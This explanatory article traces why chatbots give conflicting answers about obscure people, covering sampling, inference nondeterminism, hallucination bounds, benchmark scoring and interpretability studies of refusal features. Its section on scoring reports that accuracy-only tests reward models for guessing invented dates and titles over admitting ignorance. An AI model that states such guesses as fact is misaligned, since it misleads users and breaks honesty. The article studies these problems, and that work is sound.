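# Why chatbots give inconsistent answers about obscure people

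## How a chatbot produces an answer about a person

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow others. Different chatbots mostly agree when asked about a head of state, but they often disagree about an obscure person, someone about whom little text exists. One may give a detailed but false biography, another may decline to answer, and a third may describe someone else with the same name.

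These disagreements arise at different points between question and answer, so it helps to follow one question, "Who is Edda Marwick?", all the way through. Marwick is an invented piano tuner from Hull who has never been in the national news.

### From training text to a finished answer

Training happens months before anyone types the question. Developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). At each position, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to give the token that really came next a higher probability. The finished model contains tendencies rather than an index of documents. For example, after "Richard Feynman was born in", the tokens for "Queens" become likely. Answering from the weights alone, without looking anything up, is called parametric recall. A chatbot is using parametric recall if a local newspaper's profile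 of Marwick was in its training text and it replies "a piano tuner from Hull" without a search.

Such recall is patchy and depends on wording. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 200 people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Half had a large web presence, judged by page views, article length and number of language editions, and half had a small one. Staufer phrased five facts about each person, such as birthplace and occupation, in eleven ways and checked whether the model scored the true value above 100 false ones. With Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the true value came first 38.8% of the time for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known. The figure for the well-known people rose above 80% when only one of the eleven phrasings had to succeed. The model can therefore recall many facts under some wordings but not others,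 so two users who phrase a question differently can presumably get different facts from it.

The model writes its reply one token at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, and the computation starts again with that token added to the text. The draw is called sampling. A setting named temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. If token *i* has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it has

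$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Values of $T$ below 1 favour the front-runner, and at 0 the software always takes it.

Suppose the reply so far reads "Edda Marwick was born in", and the model assigns probabilities of 40% to York, 35% to Leeds and 25% to Hull. (These numbers are made up, and a real distribution would cover many more tokens.) At temperature 1, two people who ask the question get different towns about 65% of the time. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to roughly 46%, 36% and 18%, and the two people still get different towns about 63% of the time. At temperature 0 they both get York, which is wrong. The choice of town also affects the rest of the reply, since one that begins with Leeds may well go on to mention a music college in Leeds, so the same question can produce different facts as well as different wording.

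In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, describes a test with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", sent 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 distinct versions of the reply. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, including the date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The replies differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the code kept the order constant, all 1,000 replies were identical.

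The split is harmless for Feynman because Queens is part of New York City. For Marwick, several towns are almost equally likely, so the same rounding could change which town the model picks, though the Feynman test does not show how often that happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a stronger effect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In these models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different steps and change how often the final answer is right.

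In this example, the answer "York" is a hallucination, a plausible, specific statement that is false or has no support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes contradictions of known facts, such as the wrong capital for Saudi Arabia, from fabrications that nothing in the record can verify. Fabrications are the bigger problem with an obscure person. If a chatbot adds that Marwick once tuned a piano for a touring orchestra, a reader may find no document that confirms or refutes it.

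A model can hallucinate even when it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives York a 40% probability of being Marwick's birthplace, about 40% of all the answers to which it gives that probability should be correct. But calibration alone does not protect the reader, who sees "York" stated as fact without the 40%.

Before release, developers train the model a second time, on example conversations and on people's ratings of its replies. This later training turns a text predictor into something that responds helpfully. It can also teach abstention, or declining to answer, as in "I have no reliable information about Edda Marwick." Rewarding one of these behaviors tends to weaken the other, so a company has to choose how much to reward each. Later training also affects which facts the model recalls. Staufer compared the same models before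 and after this training and found that it raised recall for every kind of fact except sex or gender, where recall was already low and fell to near zero. Staufer suspects that developers had added safety constraints for that attribute.

Companies also place written instructions, known as a system prompt, in front of each conversation, which can change the answer without changing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company instructed Claude Opus 3 to end a reply with a warning about possible hallucination whenever the reply contained much precise information about a very obscure person. Claude Haiku 3, from the same family and with the same knowledge date of August 2023, had no such instruction. In *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic instead instructs the model to say when it is not certain that something it recalls is true, and to suggest turning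 on web search.

Web search is the optional last stage. A retrieval-augmented answer is one the model writes from documents that the system finds and adds to the model's input, such as the website of Marwick's workshop.

Chatbots don't always search the web before answering. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may search automatically or the user can select search manually, and that saved memories about the user can change the queries it sends. Two people who type the same question may therefore trigger different searches. Anthropic gave two of its 2025 models opposite instructions for questions about current events: Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to search without asking permission, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was to answer from its training and mention that the user could turn search on.

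### What "obscure" means in numbers

The most direct measure for parametric recall is the number of training documents that mention the person. Outsiders can rarely get this number because most companies keep their training text private. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counts how often each of several thousand names appears in all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text.

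It is hard to count mentions of a person by searching for their name. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of an article about the American football player Josh Allen, which later calls him just "Allen" and uses "Buffalo" for both his team and the city. A search for exact strings misses some mentions and picks up others that refer to something else. The precision of such searches fell as low as 27% as they returned more passages, while the precision of an index that linked each mention to a specific person, place or organisation stayed above 97%.

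Training data that mentions a person may still omit the fact a user asks about. For example, Marwick could appear in fifty concert programmes without any of them giving her birthplace. Small models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia answered 7.4% of a set of factual questions overall, but 66% of those where the subject and the answer often appeared in the same passage.

Researchers usually use Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the web discusses someone. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly views, partly because the makers of models such as GPT-3 had not released their training data. Page views work fairly well as a substitute across the full range of fame. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probabilities that 22 models assign to names and found an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 means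 the same order and 0 means no relation.

Page views are not a reliable guide to how often obscure people appear in the training text. Mozafari and colleagues compared mentions with page views for the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned people in their sample. The rank correlation was 0.820 for all 400, 0.557 within the most-mentioned group and 0.003 within the least-mentioned group. The gap is partly due to the design, because leaving out the middle inflates the overall figure and correlations shrink within a narrow range. Still, page views were no help in ranking the 200 least-mentioned people by their presence in the training text. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) also found a rank correlation of only 0.351 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, for people and things of all kinds, though a sample of that size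 will miss many mentions.

Everyone in the OLMo comparison had at least a Wikidata entry. Most private people have neither a Wikidata entry nor a Wikipedia article, so their page views are all zero and don't distinguish one person from another.

Anyone can gauge how obscure a person is by counting the search results for their name. Anthropic used a similar measure in its older instructions, which described obscure information as "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". But a search count for a name includes results for everyone who shares it. The count also may not match what a chatbot can reach. OpenAI tells website owners that their pages are eligible for ChatGPT's results only if they let its crawler in, and that even then placement is not guaranteed.

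A person can be obscure by one of these measures and not by another:

- A district judge may appear in thousands of archived rulings, and so in many training documents, without having a Wikipedia article.
- A minor medieval bishop may have an article that almost nobody opens.
- Someone who became news last month may have thousands of search results and no presence at all in the training text of a model released in the spring.

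The judge may do well in parametric recall, while a chatbot can answer about last month's newcomer only by searching.

### Five ways in which two answers can differ

"Inconsistent" covers several situations, and they do not all mean that a chatbot has made a mistake.

| Difference | Two answers about Edda Marwick | Must one be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory facts | Native of York / native of Leeds | Yes, and here both are |
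| One answer, one refusal | "A piano tuner from Hull" / "I have no information about her" | No |
| Facts about two people | A piano tuner / a marathon runner of the same name | No, each may fit its own Marwick |
| Different dates of knowledge | Runs a workshop / retired last spring | No, the older answer may once have been true |
| Different amounts of detail | One line / five paragraphs | No, but the longer one has more room for error |

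When a chatbot gives two birthplaces for the same name, it may have made an error about one woman or given correct information about two, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the answers alone.

Models from the same company can have different knowledge cutoffs. In July 2026, Anthropic offered both Claude Opus 5, with reliable knowledge up to the end of May 2026, and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose knowledge ends in January 2025. Without a search, their answers about a person's job or marriage may be based on information from sixteen months apart. Search narrows this gap but does not always close it, because some organisations use a version of ChatGPT that searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web, as OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes.

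The amount of detail in a chatbot's answer does not reliably show how accurate it is. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped people and things by how many statements Wikidata holds about them, then measured what share of each model's statements were right (precision) and what share of the available facts it gave (recall). In the group with the fewest Wikidata statements, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave about the same share of the facts, 34% and 35%, but 69% of GPT-5.4's statements were right, against 37% of DeepSeek's. Llama 4 Scout gave only 9% of the facts, and 46% of its statements were right, so it was less accurate than GPT-5.4 even though it gave far fewer facts.

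Each of seven cases illustrates a cause of inconsistent answers or an attempted remedy. The birthday and dissertation of Adam Kalai, an AI researcher, illustrate the contradictory claims that arise when training text states a fact once or hardly at all. Michael Batkin, an unknown name, and Andrej Karpathy, a famous one, illustrate how a model answers or refuses depending on an internal signal that the name is familiar. Biographies of more and less famous people show that accuracy falls as fame decreases. The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, concerns the change from answering from what a model learned in training to searching the web. The case of Jeffery Battle concerns the merging of namesakes, in which a chatbot attributes one person's facts to another. The last two cases concern ways to check answers. SelfCheckGPT asks one model the same question repeatedly, and a comparison of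 several chatbots that name different spouses for one person tests what a second model can add.

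## Adam Kalai's birthday and dissertation: why one-off facts are invented

Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI who studies hallucination. For the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers used the DeepSeek app on 11 May 2025 and do not report whether its web search was on.

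Two days earlier they had asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, so every answer came from what the models had learned in training.

| Chatbot | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
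| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |
| Correct answer | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

ChatGPT came closest, with the right university and a year that was off by one. All three titles would suit a machine learning researcher, so a reader who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes three wrong titles to a single chatbot, so it either describes a separate trial or loosely retells this one.

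The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and opens with an acronym instead. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers, so the pattern had persisted beyond that spring's models. Their explanation covers both pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the way developers score models afterwards.

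### Judging an answer and writing one

Pretrained models rarely misspell words but often get birthdays wrong. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. OpenAI compares this to sorting pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but even an advanced one would always make errors if the labels were the pets' birthdays.

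Kalai and colleagues make this precise by linking two tasks: writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a large pile of statements. Half are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement and can accept those above some threshold. Theorem 1 in the *Nature* version says how the two tasks are related:

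$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of statements in each.
- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") when it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
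- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements that it would accept and how often the source of the training text contains those same statements.

Edda Marwick, the invented piano tuner, is a simple test case. Suppose the only plausible statements are the 365 that give her a birthday, the training text contains none of them, and the model spreads its probability evenly. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them. It is right about the 364 false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the pile, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.5. The model accepts nothing, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

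The factor of two arises because false statements fill only half the pile, so each has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the sorting task. A model that accepts a false statement generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice that weight.

Rejecting true statements also leads to errors. Suppose the statements that a model rejects make up 30% of the source. If the model is calibrated, they also make up about 30% of what it generates. But it gives each one so little probability that the true ones make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of its output, so the rest of that 30% must be false.

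The theorem is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and there is good reason to expect this after pretraining. If a model generated the accepted statements too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant and rescaling the rest would make it predict its training text better. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to improve these predictions, so it should remove a gap that is this easy to correct.

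### From facts seen once to facts never seen

Calculating a number from Theorem 1 requires knowing how badly the model separates valid statements from errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already found a way to estimate the hallucination rate from the training data alone, for what they call arbitrary facts. These are facts that no rule predicts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model cannot work out such a fact if its training text lacks it. The estimate therefore depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is absent from the training text.

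Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate of it: the share of samples that occur exactly once. For training data this is the singleton rate. Suppose ten training examples each state a birthday. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two come from obituaries of people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. Take out any one example and check whether the other nine contain the same fact. They do for Einstein and Curie but not for either obituary. Two examples in ten would thus have been new to someone who had read the rest, so we should expect about 20% of further examples to be new as well. The singleton rate is 0.20. (It is a share of examples, not of people. Two of the four people here, or half, are singletons.)

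Kalai and Vempala concluded that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate close to the singleton rate or higher, even if its training text contains no errors. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, for example, such a model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Their version had no questions from users and no way for the model to decline. The *Nature* paper adds both in its Theorem 3:

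$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ again measures miscalibration, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question (the right answer and "I don't know"). The inequality holds with probability at least 99%.

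A model's weights cannot depend on an answer that its training text lacks, so the proof can treat the true answers to those questions as if they were picked at random after training. Whatever the model accepts or rejects, it then separates true answers from false ones no better, on average, than a coin toss would. Its error rate on these answers is one half, and the factor of two in Theorem 1 turns this into a hallucination rate roughly equal to the missing mass.

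Suppose every question asks for a birthday, so each has 364 wrong dates. Suppose also that the singleton rate is 0.20 and the model is perfectly calibrated.

| Term | 100 million examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| Wrong-answer term, 2/364 | −0.0055 | −0.0055 |
| Sample-size term, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | −0.0146 | −0.1179 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
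| Lower bound | about 0.18 | about 0.08 |

With 100 million examples, the model must hallucinate on at least 18% of questions. The bound for one million examples is lower, at 8%, because the singleton rate of a smaller sample is a less certain estimate of the missing mass. A model with less training text doesn't necessarily hallucinate less. Below about 330,000 examples, the bound here is negative and gives no information. Miscalibration is also subtracted from the bound, so a $\delta$ of 0.05 would reduce 18% to 13%.

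Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be much higher. They describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every birthday in its training text. For everyone else, it either abstains, as often as the source does, or picks one of the 365 dates at random. In the case with 100 million training examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

So the algorithm gets the singletons right, and all its mistakes concern people whose birthdays it never saw. The theorem uses the number of one-off facts to estimate how many others are missing from the training data. It doesn't imply that a model will forget a fact it has seen once. Measurements of accuracy by fame show that real models do often fail to recall rare facts, but those errors are in addition to the ones the theorem covers.

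The 18% is also an average over all questions, weighted by how often each person's birthday, such as Einstein's, appears in the training text. The errors are concentrated on people whose birthdays are missing from that text, for whom a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365. The error rate should therefore be much higher for someone who mostly asks about obscure people. Their answers should also contradict each other, because a calibrated model with no information about a date spreads its probability over many dates and may draw a different one each time.

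In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control completely. They made training sets of 10,000 film facts, each consisting of an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied how often the facts repeated. They used these sets to train bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is only half the singleton rate, but the theory's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

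Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The repetition makes a model overconfident about a few facts it has learned well, which leaves less probability for invented ones. This is a reason to question the common practice of removing duplicates from training text. I'd call the evidence supportive rather than independent, because the paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and institutions of Kalai and Vempala.

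### Where the bound stops

The bound applies to calibrated models straight out of pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 and the other chatbots in Kalai's examples had also gone through later training, which can teach a model to abstain. Suppose the training text always gives a date, but a model answers every birthday question with "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it also never generates the dates in its training text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. A model that escapes the theorem this way is no longer calibrated, but later training often reduces calibration anyway. Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

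*Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and declined everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use as a chatbot. Xing's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* overstates the result by calling hallucinations mathematically inevitable, because it leaves out the condition that the model be calibrated.

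Giving up calibration is not enough by itself, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look at a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model generates a statement absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Then, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$,

$$g(H) \ge g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

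where $g(H)$ is the hallucination rate, $g(U)$ is the innovation rate, $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of unseen ones. Take at most 1,000 true statements, a million unseen ones and a model that says something new 30% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 29.4% of its output is false. In other words, almost everything new that it says is wrong, whether or not it is calibrated.

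More training text does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on which statements are true might remove it. The model can also avoid the problem by abstaining, since a stock phrase such as "I don't know" is not really a new statement.

The dissertation fits the theory less well than the birthday does. An obituary may be the only text that gives someone's date of birth, but academics want people to find their work. Kalai and Vempala point out that even papers nobody cites tend to appear on CVs, university pages and several indexes. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training data, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent them, but invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

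Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum and that models can make further errors for other reasons. In this case they blame poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model's weights must also hold many other kinds of information. They take this as an argument for letting models consult a database.

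The 2025 paper has a clearer example of a poor model. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly found one. But R1 also wrongly said that Kalai wrote his dissertation at Harvard, so working step by step evidently doesn't recover a title it can't recall. Rarity may still have played a part in that error. This is plausible but untested, because Kalai and colleagues did not count how often his dissertation appears in any model's training text.

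### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach models to abstain whenever they would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little incentive to do this, because they compare models mainly by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. By that measure, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that guesses 10 September for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none, so over thousands of questions the model that guesses scores higher.

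Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors can score 5 or 6.

Results from two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the last row below, each error subtracts a point.

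| Result per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Correct minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, even though it makes more than three times as many errors as the other model. Deducting about a twelfth of a point per error would be enough to reverse the order. OpenAI's blog post reports a similar pattern from an earlier test, in which the model with the higher accuracy (24% against 22%) also had the higher error rate (75% against 26%).

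Penalties for errors are an old idea, familiar from school exams. What Kalai and colleagues add is that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and an abstention earns 0, then a model that is right with probability $q$ can expect $q - (1-q)L$ points from answering. It should answer only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

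The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. The model that gave York a 40% probability of being Marwick's birthplace should therefore answer "York" when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is 1.

When GPT-5-mini was told that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, it left only 1.5% of questions unanswered, down from 63.2%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above the 20.2% that o4-mini scored under the same instruction. Its lower score in the ordinary test was therefore due to declining to answer more often rather than having less knowledge. Users can also get inconsistent answers this way, since adding one sentence to a question can turn a refusal into a guess.

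Stating a penalty does not make a model cautious enough, though. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Comparing two answers from the same model improved scores under stated penalties but lowered accuracy in the ordinary test, which would have counted against any developer who adopted this check.

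Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Some birthdays are not on the web, and when a search finds nothing, accuracy scoring still favours making up a date over admitting that there is no answer.

The main objection to open rubrics is that they don't resemble real use. People who ask a chatbot about a piano tuner rarely state a penalty for mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues concede that closed scoring is more realistic in this respect. They defend open rubrics because the harm an error does depends on the situation. A made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and a test that doesn't state the penalty has no agreed standard for when a guess is reasonable. They also accept that closed tests with penalties suited to each situation could measure whether a model can judge the potential harm for itself. That ability matters more to someone asking about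 an obscure person, because a model that abstains when a question mentions a penalty may still guess when the question doesn't.

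## Michael Batkin and Andrej Karpathy: why a model declines one name and answers for another

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal sign that it is about to guess. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, and reported their findings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They also asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

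### A refusal that is on by default

A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable network to imitate part of Haiku. This network splits the activity into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of sport. The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then checked the resulting diagram by turning features up or down in Haiku itself.

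Outside the chat format, Haiku showed no caution about Batkin. It continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which is reasonable for a text predictor because such a sentence usually ends with a sport. In the chat format, the refusal comes about as follows:

1. The question activates features related to sport, which push towards naming one.
2. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push towards an apology. They seem to be active by default in every chat.
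3. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
4. A familiar name can switch the refusal off. Michael Jordan's name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". Batkin's name doesn't do this, so the apology wins.

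On this account, Haiku declines by default and answers only if the name activates enough of the "known" features.

When the researchers turned up the "known" features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess, instead of declining to answer. It sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" when they turned down the "known answer" features during the Jordan question.

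Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work needed settings well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from that quarter.

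### Why a half-known person can be riskier than an unknown one

Asked about Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper he had written, and none of the "known answer" features was active. When the researchers turned those features on, Haiku made up an answer. For Karpathy, by contrast, several of the same features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" group. When the researchers turned them down far enough, Haiku declined to answer.

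The features respond to the name, but the question was about a paper. Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy and associated him with deep learning without being able to recall a title. Once the refusal was turned off, a famous deep learning paper was a plausible guess.

The same thing could happen to Edda Marwick. If her name appears nowhere in the training text, the default refusal will probably hold. If concert programmes mention her often but never give her birthplace, her name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model would then guess a town. Lindsey and colleagues traced only one example of this kind of mistake, so it is unclear how often real models make it.

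Fame alone doesn't seem to cause such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. In one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The study attributes the errors to associations between a person and a particular institution, award, role or field. Karpathy's supposed paper fits this explanation, since the field links him to it.

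### How much the familiarity signal controls

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features like Haiku's in smaller, open models. They studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

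They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete several facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then gave each feature a separation score,

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where $f_{\text{unknown}}$ and $f_{\text{known}}$ are the shares of unknown and known names on which the feature is active. A feature that fires on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.6. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One fired on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and its counterpart fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". However, Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name between the two groups, so their test leaves out many of the half-known cases where the signal is most likely to mislead.

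Next they changed the model's behavior by steering, which means adding a feature to the activity while the model reads the question:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the original activity, $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The push was about twice as large as the original activity. Steering towards "unknown" made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering towards "known" reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

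The "unknown" feature also affected recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. Steering the model towards "unknown" made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was known. If the feature activated by mistake, the model could therefore fail to recall a fact that it would otherwise have retrieved.

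Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to chat, but the features also influenced refusals in the chat version. This suggests that later training teaches the model to refuse using a signal it had already learned in pretraining. Asking the chat model whether it was sure it knew a name didn't reveal this signal well, because the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

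*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found a similar effect in Gemma-4-12B, a newer model. Brzezinka used Polish questions containing 126 athletes' names, of which 42 were well known, 42 obscure and 42 invented. Subtracting the model's average activity for unfamiliar names from its average for familiar ones gave a single direction for familiarity.

- Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%.
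- Pushing towards "familiar" cut refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead.
- Random pushes of the same size never produced a refusal and often reduced the output to gibberish.

This is strong evidence that the direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that it normally does. Brzezinka also used the same athletes to find and test the direction.

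Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the features that Ferrando and colleagues had published. They confirmed that strong steering works, raising refusals on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. But steering this strong pushes the "unknown" feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary questions. When Che and Li set the feature to a high but natural value, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

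The model declined questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often than matched questions about known names. If the "unknown" feature were responsible, copying its value from an unknown name to a known one should have produced most of that difference. It produced about 12% of the difference, and the "known" feature produced about 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

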